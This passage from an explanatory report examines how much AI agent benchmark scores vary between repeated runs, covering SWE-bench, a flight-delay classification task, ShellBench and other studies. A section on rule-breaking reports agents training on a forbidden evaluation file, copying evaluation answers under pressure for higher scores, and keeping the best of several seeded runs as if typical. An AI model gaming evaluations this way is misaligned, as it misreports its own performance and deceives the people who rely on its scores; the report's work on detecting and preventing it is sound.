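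Thinking Machines also asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". To fix this, the researchers replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the replacement software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

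LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a lower-overhead alternative, LLM-42, which enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. It concludes that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem.

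Determinism helps a researcher reproduce an attempt exactly, for example to find a bug, but it doesn't make one attempt more informative. If the agent would solve a task half the time under slightly different rounding, a deterministic system still produces the same one of the two outcomes every time. Similarly, Wang points out that fixing the random seed works only while the model stays exactly the same. A researcher comparing two models, or a model before and after training, still gets a new random draw for each.

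### Where two attempts diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task, starting immediately after the shared instructions, and recorded the position of the first token that differed. They also expressed this position as a percentage of the whole attempt. On nano-agent, the median first difference was:

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
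| DeepSWE-preview | token 5 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | token 9 | token 32 |

According to the paper's abstract, attempts often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, while its conclusion puts the median within the first 1%. Either way, nearly all the work comes after the split. One different word can change the rest of a sentence, then the plan, then the first command the agent runs. The output of that command goes back into the model's context and affects every later step.

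One pair of attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shows how this can happen. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt guessed a file and searched only that one, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax, and the second completed the task.

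This example is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the early difference decided the outcome. The first attempt had found the right file and could still have succeeded, so the decisive mistake may have come much later. Two attempts at a recommended temperature will almost always differ within a few words, whether or not they reach the same result. The average scores also don't support the idea that an earlier split causes more variation, since temperature zero delayed the first difference by dozens of tokens without reducing the spread between runs.

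Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, because early differences have more steps to spread. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing tasks of different lengths. But longer attempts also give an agent more chances to notice and correct a mistake. A direct test would restart many attempts from the same intermediate point and measure how the success rate changes as that point moves later.

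### How many runs a comparison needs

The study includes a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a researcher needs to detect a real improvement reliably. The table gives the number of runs needed for each of two agents at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study. It assumes a test that detects a real gain 80% of the time and reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none.

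| Real gain | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

In the typical case, a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Nine runs of each of two agents require 9,000 attempts, and 36 runs of each require 36,000, which is more than half of the attempts in the study. The 40,000 attempts that Bjarnason's group made on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU-hours.

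Nine runs is a planning estimate, because researchers don't know a new agent's standard deviation in advance. For 500 independent pass-or-fail attempts, the standard deviation can't exceed about 2.2 points, and at that maximum, detecting a 2-point gain would take 20 runs. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test of this assumption, although the test can't detect much with only ten runs.

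### Whether a gain of 2 or 3 points is noise

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Suppose a researcher runs a new agent and an old one once each, and the two are equally good, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The new agent will beat the old one by at least 2 points about 17% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 8% of the time. With the lowest standard deviation in the study, 0.7 points, a false gain of at least 2 points would appear only about 2% of the time. So the warning is right for a typical agent and a 2-point gain, but less convincing for a 3-point gain.

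Chance can produce a more convincing false improvement if researchers try several versions and publish the best. If five new versions are exactly as good as the old agent, the best of them will beat it by 3 points or more about a quarter of the time, again assuming one run each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

However, a gain that could be noise can still be real. DeepSWE-preview scored 3 points higher on R2E-Gym than on nano-agent. With ten runs of each, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. One run of each would usually not have been enough to tell.

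The power analysis also covers only the variation between runs. It concerns which agent is better on these 500 tasks, while most readers want to know which is better at repairing software in general. A different set of 500 faults might have favoured the other agent. Wang criticises other work for using the spread between runs as its only measure of noise, and the criticism applies here too. Wang's rule of thumb for one attempt per task also includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference between two agents that score around 50%, so the difference would have to be more than 4 points to be significant by the usual standard.

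Repeated runs still help a great deal when the two agents are similar. Wang compared two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. In this comparison, the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much uncertainty as individual attempts did. The choice of tasks may matter more between very different models, and more runs on the same tasks will not reduce the uncertainty it causes.

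OpenAI reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Noise is unlikely to explain the full 6-point gain, but training on the benchmark's solutions could account for some of it. Gains of 1 or 2 points along the way are much harder to interpret.

The study's exact figures may not apply to those systems, because its three models are open-weight and scored between 16% and 64%. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks has less room for variation, although its scores could still vary by a point or more if many of its successes depend partly on luck.

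All the results also come from one benchmark of Python repairs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, gives examples of large swings between attempts in closed models too. On one expense task, a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common large swings are.

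Bjarnason and colleagues also left out context compaction, in which the harness shortens or summarises earlier material as an attempt gets long. Many commercial agents rely on it. A summary could remove an early mistake or repeat it as an established fact, so compaction could make results more or less consistent.

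## One machine-learning task attempted 584 times

Each attempt at a SWE-bench task either passes or fails, so the results can't show how much better a good attempt is than an ordinary one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this difference on a continuous scale in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. In September 2026, they gave agents the same data-science task 584 times and scored the resulting programs.

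Each agent started with a working program that trains a classifier to predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The classifier uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and predicts from eight facts about each flight: month, day of the month, day of the week, departure time, airline, origin, destination and distance. The agent could rewrite the training code, for example by combining these facts into new features or changing XGBoost's settings. It could run up to 40 experiments of at most two minutes each.

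The training file held 100,000 flights from 2005. An evaluation file held another 100,000 from 2006, with the correct answers included. Agents could use the evaluation file to measure their progress and decide when to stop training a classifier, but they could not train on it. The researchers scored the final program on a separate holdout set of a million flights from 2006 that no agent saw. Half of the flights in each set were late.

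The score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen late flight than to a randomly chosen on-time one. Suppose a classifier gives three late flights risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three on-time flights risks of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a late flight with an on-time one, and the late flight has the higher risk in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The starting program scored 0.7148, and each gain of 0.01 means the classifier ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly.

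The scoring adds little noise. With a million flights in the holdout, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.0005, and retraining the same program changed its score by about 0.0002. Differences of 0.01 or more between attempts therefore come from the programs the agents wrote.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings, each of which combines one harness with one model:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
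|---|---|---|---|
| Harnesses | six | pi, OpenCode and Hermes | pi, OpenCode and Hermes |
| Models | six hosted versions of open-weight models | GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3, a larger relative of GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Attempts per pairing | 3 | 52 | 52 |
| Total attempts | 116 | 312 | 156 |

Study 1's total includes eight attempts with a seventh model, which the researchers stopped early because of a usage quota. Study 2 provides the best evidence about variation because it repeated each of six pairings 52 times with the same data, instructions, budget and type of machine.

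### Typical and best attempts

In Study 2, 302 of the 312 attempts were compliant, meaning that their programs followed the task's data rules. Their scores were:

| Compliant attempts | AUC | Gain over the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.7220 | 0.0072 |
| Median | 0.7412 | 0.0264 |
| 95th percentile | 0.7587 | 0.0439 |
| Best of all 302 | 0.7695 | 0.0547 |

The 95th-percentile attempt gained about 1.7 times as much as the median attempt, and the best gained about twice as much. The median and 95th-percentile scores differ by 0.0175, about 35 times the standard error of the scoring, so the gap is too large to be scoring noise. But it is moderate, since the median program ranks 25.9% of pairs wrongly and the 95th-percentile program ranks 24.1% wrongly.

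The bad attempts fell slightly further below the median than the good ones rose above it. The scores show no sign of a long upper tail, in which a rare attempt does far better than the rest. If they followed a bell curve with the same spread, the best of 302 would typically be about 0.773, a little above the actual best.

The moderate spread probably arises partly because an agent can run 40 experiments in each attempt, see their scores and discard its worst ideas before delivering a program. The study did not vary the number of experiments, so it can't show how much this matters.

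Attempts by the same pairing also differed in how much computing they did. Within pairings, the rank correlation between processor time and score was 0.55, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. The 95 attempts that used less than a quarter of the processor budget each still ran all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computing. The correlation doesn't prove that forcing an agent to use more computing would help, since an agent may continue with computationally heavy methods because they are already working.

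### Why a few attempts cannot rank the agents

The average scores of the six pairings were close together:

| Pairing | Compliant attempts | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
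| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The highest and lowest means differ by 0.0095, which is less than the median standard deviation within a single pairing, 0.0107. Some of the differences between pairings are still real, because a mean of about 50 attempts has a standard error of 0.0015, and the means of six equally good pairings would typically span only about 0.004.

Comparisons based on only a few attempts often rank harnesses in the wrong order. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi's mean was 0.0053 higher than OpenCode's. If a researcher makes three attempts with each and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0091, so OpenCode, the weaker of the two, will come out ahead 28% of the time. For pi and Hermes on the same model, whose means were only 0.0015 apart, the weaker harness will come out ahead 44% of the time, which is close to chance. Ariño de la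 Rubia and Pafka found that this rate was between 28% and 44% for every pair of harnesses on the same model.

More attempts reduce the error slowly. If the measured means are correct, OpenCode would still beat pi about 14% of the time with ten attempts each and about 3% with thirty. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting even this gap takes about 66 attempts per pairing.

In Study 1, a typical small comparison, the gap between the best and worst harness averages on four of the six models was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of three attempts by one pairing of harness and model. Six equally good harnesses would produce nearly as large a gap by chance. The researchers chose the three harnesses for Study 2 because they had the highest averages on some of the models in Study 1, so other harnesses may have been excluded through bad luck.

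A planned change of model had a larger effect. Averaged over the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher than GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference of about seven standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But if someone tried each model once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time. The gain also seemed to depend on the harness. It was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. This would explain why pi came last on GLM-5.3 Flash but first on GLM-5.3, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after they had the data.

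Three attempts are enough to show a very large difference. In Study 1, an attempt on DeepSeek V4 Flash cost an average of $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, at list prices. The most expensive pi attempt cost $0.11 and the cheapest Claude Code attempt cost $1.21. Most of the gap arose because the hosting service charged less when it reused text it had already processed, which it could do with pi but mostly failed to do with Claude Code.

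### Keeping the best of several attempts

A user who wants a good classifier does not need to know which agent is best on average. They can make several attempts, reject any that break the rules and keep the one with the highest score on the evaluation file. The table shows the holdout scores of the programs this policy would have kept in Study 2:

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
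|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Going from one attempt to three raised the median by 0.0081, and going to ten raised it by 0.0136. Ten attempts raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076, so the main benefit of more attempts is protection against a bad one.

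This follows from the formula F(x)^k for the best of k attempts, where F(x) is the share of single attempts that score x or less. The 5th percentile of best-of-10 is the score at which F(x)^10 = 0.05, which is the 74th percentile of single attempts. The 95th percentile of best-of-10 is only slightly higher in the distribution than that of single attempts, at the 99.5th percentile. If the distribution had a long upper tail, that small shift could still raise the score a lot, but here the scores near the top are close together.

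Selecting the best of several attempts raises scores because of the same variation that makes ranking difficult. The best of three attempts with the lowest-scoring pairing, pi on GLM-5.3 Flash, had a median of 0.7460, almost the same as the 0.7462 for one attempt with the highest-scoring pairing. Three attempts can also replace a more expensive model. Across the three harnesses, best-of-3 with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473 and cost about $1.90 at list prices, compared with 0.7482 and about $9.50 for a single attempt with the larger GLM-5.3.

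Selection worked this well because, within each pairing, scores on the evaluation file and the holdout ranked attempts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Both sets of data came from the same year. Choosing directly by holdout score would have raised the average by at most 0.00005. By contrast, the reward models that Brown's group used to choose among mathematical answers often failed to pick the correct ones.

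The researchers calculated the results of this policy from the recorded attempts, after they had scored them. If a pairing has n attempts and the rules exclude m of them, the policy keeps the compliant attempt ranked r-th from the bottom with probability

((m+r)/n)^k − ((m+r−1)/n)^k.

Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash made 52 attempts, of which 5 were non-compliant (n = 52, m = 5). With k = 3, the policy would keep the best of the 47 compliant attempts 5.7% of the time. It would reject all three attempts and return nothing with probability (5/52)^3, or about 0.09%.

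Like the plug-in estimate of pass@k, this formula assumes drawing with replacement, so it slightly underestimates the expected best score. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of this kind and their downward bias. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an estimator using groups of k different attempts is unbiased. Drawing with replacement makes little difference here. With 52 attempts and k = 10, the best attempt appears in 18% of groups if repeats are allowed and 19% if they are not.

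### Rule-breaking at the top of the distribution

All the results so far exclude ten attempts in Study 2 that broke the data rules, including the seven highest-scoring attempts in the study. Excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the median best-of-3 result.

Five of the ten added the evaluation file to their training data. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on the hidden holdout, all higher than any compliant attempt. They had not seen the holdout, but the evaluation file gave them twice as much training data as the rules allowed. Its flights also came from 2006, the same year as the holdout, while the permitted training data came from 2005. Their classifiers may really have been better, but their scores don't show what an agent can achieve with the permitted data.

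The other five attempts computed features from the whole batch of flights that the program was scoring. For example, a program could count the flights in the batch that leave from the same airport and use that count as a sign of congestion. The prediction for one flight then depends on which other flights are in the file, and could change or become useless when an airline asks about a single flight. These attempts scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. Breaking this rule did not always help, since the lowest score is below the starting program's.

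To find the violations, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic checks on every delivered program. One traced the evaluation answers through the code to see whether they reached the training step. The other looked for statistics computed on the flights being scored. Anthropic's Claude helped read the flagged code and drafted a verdict on each case, and the researchers took responsibility for the verdicts. They cleared seven flagged programs across the studies, including four that the checks had misread. The checks would have missed any violation of a kind they weren't designed to find.

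Only about 3% of attempts broke the rules, but the more attempts an evaluator makes, the more likely it is that the best score comes from breaking them. Seven of the 312 attempts broke the rules and beat every compliant attempt. If someone draws k attempts at random from the study and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping one of those seven is 1 − (305/312)^k, which is 2% for one attempt, 7% for three, 20% for ten and 90% for a hundred. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has found a similar problem in its own measurements.

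Including the ten attempts that broke the rules also changes how the pairings rank by average, though it barely changes the overall spread between them. Among compliant attempts, OpenCode has the highest average on GLM-5.3 Flash and pi has the highest on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. With all attempts included, Hermes has the highest average on both. Four of the five attempts that trained on the evaluation file were by Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash.

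A much larger study found that agents broke the rules far more often when users demanded better scores. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks with the evaluation answers in the working folder. After each of up to 30 rounds, an automated user reported the score and pressed for a higher one. In 403 of 1,326 attempts, the agents used the answers as a shortcut, mostly by copying them into their predictions or training on them. Stronger agents did so more often.

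Hidden data exposed many of these shortcuts. In one handwriting task, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the evaluation answers and got a perfect public score of 1.00, but scored 0.00 on the private data. The flight study's holdout could not expose rule-breaking this way, because training on the evaluation file also raised the holdout score. The researchers tested a screen that flags an attempt if its best evaluation score is more than 0.03 above its holdout score. It would have rejected two compliant attempts and missed two that trained on the evaluation answers.

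Clear instructions can help. Chen, Lau and colleagues tested four agents on three tasks. All 12 attempts exploited the answers under the usual instructions, but only one in 12 did when the instructions explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction. The flight task's rules stated the purpose of each file but did not explicitly ban this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend removing the opportunity by keeping the evaluation answers behind a program that returns only a score. To catch programs that use the whole batch to predict each flight, an evaluator can change the other flights and check whether the prediction for one flight changes.

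The highest scores do not always come from rule-breaking. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the agent with the most exploit attempts made them in 5.3% of its trials. Most attempts earned nothing because the grader used its own clean copy of the code and hidden checks. Only eight earned any reward, and setting those scores to zero changed no model's rank.

An agent can break the rules by keeping the best of several results within a single attempt. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents' records and found four violations by GPT models. In three of them, the agent had rerun the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. A reader would take that score for a typical result of the recipe, when it was the best of several runs.

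### The same programs on flights from 2007

The evaluation file and the holdout both came from 2006, so the agents had tuned their programs to the same year used for the final score. To see how well the improvements held up on a later year, the researchers retrained 464 programs from Studies 2 and 3 on the original training data and scored them on a million flights from 2007.

| | 2006 holdout | 2007 flights |
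|---|---|---|
| Average gain of compliant programs | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Compliant programs worse than the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Span of the six pairing means | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median standard deviation within a pairing | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from best-of-3 | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the average gain remained when the programs were tested on the later year. The starting program scored slightly better on that year, at 0.7175, so the year was not simply harder to predict. The researchers did not test why the gain shrank, but much of the agents' improvement was evidently specific to 2006.

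Choosing the best attempt lost even more of its value. Within pairings, the correlation between the 2006 and 2007 rankings was only 0.38, so the best program for 2006 was often not the best for 2007. Attempts also differed less from one another on the 2007 flights, so even a perfect selection rule would have gained only about 0.005 with three attempts. A team that plans to use its classifier next year should therefore check the chosen program on data from a later period than the data used to choose it.

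The programs that had trained on the evaluation file stayed well ahead of the compliant ones in 2007. This supports the view that more recent data helped them, and it means that even a test on a later year would not have revealed the violation.

### How far one task can be generalised

These effect sizes come from one prediction task with one dataset. The data also gave each flight's actual departure time, although the agents were told it was the scheduled time. Every attempt had this same extra information, so comparisons between attempts are still fair, but the scores overstate how well anyone could predict delays in advance.

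A classifier with a higher AUC is also not always more useful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka imagined a team that applies two of the classifiers, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, to a million cases a month, 1% of which are positive. If the team can review 20,000 cases, the classifier with the higher AUC finds 1,351 positives and the other finds 1,287. If the team can review only 5,000, the classifier with the higher AUC finds 562 and the other finds 603. The order can reverse because AUC measures how well a classifier ranks all the cases, and the team reviews only those ranked highest.

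The spread between attempts can be much smaller on other tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran a computer-operating agent five times on each of 50 tasks, and 48 tasks received the same score every time. The average score was 90.8%, and keeping the best of the five attempts at each task raised it only to 91.6%.

The spread between attempts may be larger where success depends on having a good idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at six scientific machine-learning problems. Gains from routine engineering, such as using a stronger existing model, were similar across attempts, while gains from a new insight into the problem varied more. The evidence is limited, with only four attempts per problem, but it is consistent with the moderate spread in the flight task, where an agent can make steady progress by testing features and settings.

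Bjarnason's group found that agents are hard to rank from one run on SWE-bench Verified, and the same difficulty arises on benchmarks with continuous scores. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on how much running time they could remove from 32 scientific programs. Two agents ran the whole benchmark three times, and their overall scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. The two leading agents were at least 10 points ahead of the rest, but most of the others were within a few points of their neighbours, too close to rank from one run.

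## How repeatable the 2026 models are

The agents in the SWE-bench and flight-delay experiments used open-weight models weaker than the best of 2026, and Bjarnason's group suspected that stronger models give more consistent results. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *ShellBench*. In November 2026, they made 53,100 attempts with 12 models, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

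ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks for a personal assistant, such as finding a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at. The researchers grouped more than 10 million real requests by topic, and developers built tasks around the common topics. Each task comes with a folder of files, often including outdated or contradictory ones that the agent has to sort out. Each model ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort and attempted every task three times in each combination. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 agents.

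### Always, sometimes and never

Across all harnesses and effort levels, Astra had a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. These three numbers determine how often a group of three attempts contained three, two, one or no successes. The last column shows what those frequencies would be if Astra had the same success rate on every task.

| Successes in three attempts | Astra | If every success rate were 62.5% |
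|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra succeeded every time in about 49% of groups of three attempts, never in 25% and sometimes in 26%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, pass@3 would be 95% and 70% of groups would have mixed results.

The percentages are shares of groups of attempts, not of tasks. Astra has 1,500 groups, one for each combination of task, harness and effort level. It may solve a task reliably in one harness but not in another. Three successes don't prove an agent is reliable, since one with an 80% success rate succeeds three times in a row about half the time.

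The share of mixed groups directly measures within-task variation. With success rate p, the chance of mixed results in three attempts is 1 − p³ − (1−p)³ = 3p(1−p). Since 26.3% of Astra's groups are mixed, the average of p(1−p) is a third of that, or 0.088. The total variance at a pass@1 of 62.5% is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, so about 37% of Astra's variance is within groups, and the rest comes from differences in success rate between groups.

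Most of the within-task variance comes from borderline tasks. A task with a 50% success rate contributes 0.25 to the sum of p(1−p), nearly three times as much as a task with a 90% success rate and about 25 times as much as one with a 99% success rate.

Koc and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small. They split each agent's results into three sets of 300 attempts, and the standard deviation of the three scores had a median of 2.0 points. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation would be about 1.9 points, given that 33% of groups of three attempts at the same task, across all agents, had mixed results. As on SWE-bench Verified, total scores were stable even though results on many individual tasks changed between attempts.

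They also hide how close the leading models are. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, averaged 61.4%, 1.1 points below Astra. With one run of each model on the 100 tasks, Sol would score higher than Astra about 40% of the time.

### How the grading affects consistency

GPT-6.1 Sol also graded 90 of the 100 tasks. The judge checked each attempt against a list of criteria, typically seven or eight, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them. A single wrong judgment can therefore change the result.

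Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions on individual criteria, and their consensus matched the judge on 250 of 278. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so when the judge gave a verdict, it was too strict more often than too lenient. This comparison does not measure how often the judge graded a whole task correctly.

A smaller check is more worrying for repeatability. The judge graded 40 unchanged submissions several times each and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. If it graded each submission three times, an agent that submitted identical work on every attempt would still have mixed results about 15% of the time. With only 40 submissions, the true rate could easily be half or double that. But random grading errors make an agent look less consistent than it is, and they could account for a large part of Astra's 26%.

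Consistent errors and strict criteria have the opposite effect, because they can make good work fail repeatedly. In the restaurant task, 522 of the agents' 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision. A user who just wants a good restaurant would therefore find these agents far more reliable than their scores suggest. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

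### Twelve models on the same tasks

Koc and colleagues report pass@1 and pass^3 for every model. If a model's success rates follow a Beta distribution, these two numbers are enough to fit the distribution's two parameters and estimate how often the model's results are mixed.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Mixed results (estimated) | Share of variation within groups (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
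| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 29% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 31% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 27% | 38% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 43% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 35% | 47% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 38% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 40% | 57% |
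| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 33% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 22% | 48% |

The fit agrees well with the measurements where it can be checked. It gives 27% mixed results for Astra, compared with a measured 26%, and averages 33% over all 59 agents, which matches the measured average.

The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, has the fewest mixed results because it fails most tasks every time. Mixed results are most common among models that solve around 40% or 50% of the tasks, and less common among the strongest models. As a model improves, its results on a benchmark can therefore become less repeatable before they become more repeatable.

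To allow for this, the last column gives each model's within-group variation as a percentage of the total possible at its average score. The four leading models have values between 38% and 43%, and the other eight between 47% and 59%. This is decent evidence that the leaders are more consistent than their higher scores alone would make them. But there is no clear trend among the other eight, and models of similar strength can differ. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full have almost the same pass@1, but Opus succeeded in all three attempts more often.

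Even the best models are not yet dependable. Under the same fit, Astra would succeed ten times in a row in only about 37% of cases. Random errors by the judge would account for some of the shortfall from 100%.

### Evidence that stronger models vary less

The strongest example of repeatability comes from *cua-speedrun*, whose 50 tasks involve operating ordinary desktop software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent was Astra at low reasoning effort, working in OpenAI's Codex harness. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five attempts, two in four attempts, and six in none. Its overall success rate was 87.2%. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, it would have completed only about 25 of them all five times.

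The five runs differed in full completions on only two tasks. The agent failed both in the first run, which scored 87.6%, and completed both in the next four, which each scored 91.6%.

The agent's actions varied between attempts at the same task. For example, all five attempts to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet succeeded, but one took seven rounds of actions, entering formulas for successive rows, while another took two because it filled the whole column at once.

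Faster screenshots made the results slightly less repeatable. The agent sometimes saw the screen before a program had finished responding, and it completed 40 tasks every time, five only sometimes and five never. The researchers repeated attempts only with Astra, so the study can't show whether a weaker model would have been less consistent.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a weaker model with a stronger one. Agents were given 90 cases in which a system built from many small services had failed. They examined logs and measurements and named the components most likely to have caused the failure. A program, rather than a language model, graded the answers and counted a case as solved if the first component named was a true cause.

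The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol three times each, both in Codex and in a simple harness that lets the model query the data.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average solved, query harness | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average solved, Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Solved in some runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

About 30 of the 90 cases had mixed results across attempts with Luna, compared with six or seven with Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. Most of Sol's advantage came from reliably solving cases that Luna solved only occasionally.

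Part of this drop was inevitable, because an agent that solves 87% of cases, as Sol does, can have fewer mixed cases than one that solves 69%, as Luna does. The share of mixed cases is highest when every case has the same success rate, which would make it 64% for Luna and 34% for Sol. Luna's observed share is just over half of its maximum and Sol's is about a fifth, so Sol was more consistent even after allowing for its higher average.

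A single run with Luna was also an unreliable measure of its overall performance. In Codex, its three runs solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases. If chance affected each case independently, a range this wide would occur only about one time in fifty. Something may therefore have affected many cases in the same run, although with three runs the range could still be due to chance. Sol's runs differed by at most 4.5 points.

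### Aptitude, unreliability and pass^k

Bi and colleagues summarised their repeated runs with two measures from Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which found that splitting a request over several turns mainly makes models less reliable. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over many attempts, which is how well the model does on a good attempt. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so it measures how far a bad attempt falls below a good one.

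For a pass-or-fail task with many attempts, the 90th-percentile attempt passes if the success rate is above 10%, and the 10th-percentile attempt fails if the success rate is below 90%. The average unreliability over a benchmark is therefore the share of tasks that are borderline, with success rates between 10% and 90%.

Three attempts are too few to estimate these percentiles, so Bi and colleagues instead used the best and worst of the three results for each case. Aptitude then equals pass@3, and unreliability equals pass@3 minus pass^3. On ShellBench, Astra's aptitude would be 75.1% and its unreliability 26.3%.

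The simplified version depends on the number of attempts. A task with a 90% success rate has mixed results 27% of the time in three attempts and 65% of the time in ten. An agent can look less reliable just because someone tested it more often, so unreliability figures are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts. The percentile version does not keep growing with more attempts.

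Other benchmarks have adopted pass^k, the consistency measure from τ-bench. Koc and colleagues list APEX-Agents, for example, as reporting pass^8 for banking, consulting and legal tasks. But pass^k depends on ability as well as consistency, so a model can score low because its results vary or because it always fails. Reporting pass@k or pass@1 alongside it distinguishes these cases.

### Large swings on long tasks

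Results on longer tasks are less reassuring. *SaaS-Bench* contains 106 tasks in business software, such as approving an expense claim in one application, recording the payment in a second and logging the work in a third. Tasks average over 100 steps, and most involve at least two applications. Automatic checks award points for each part of the work.

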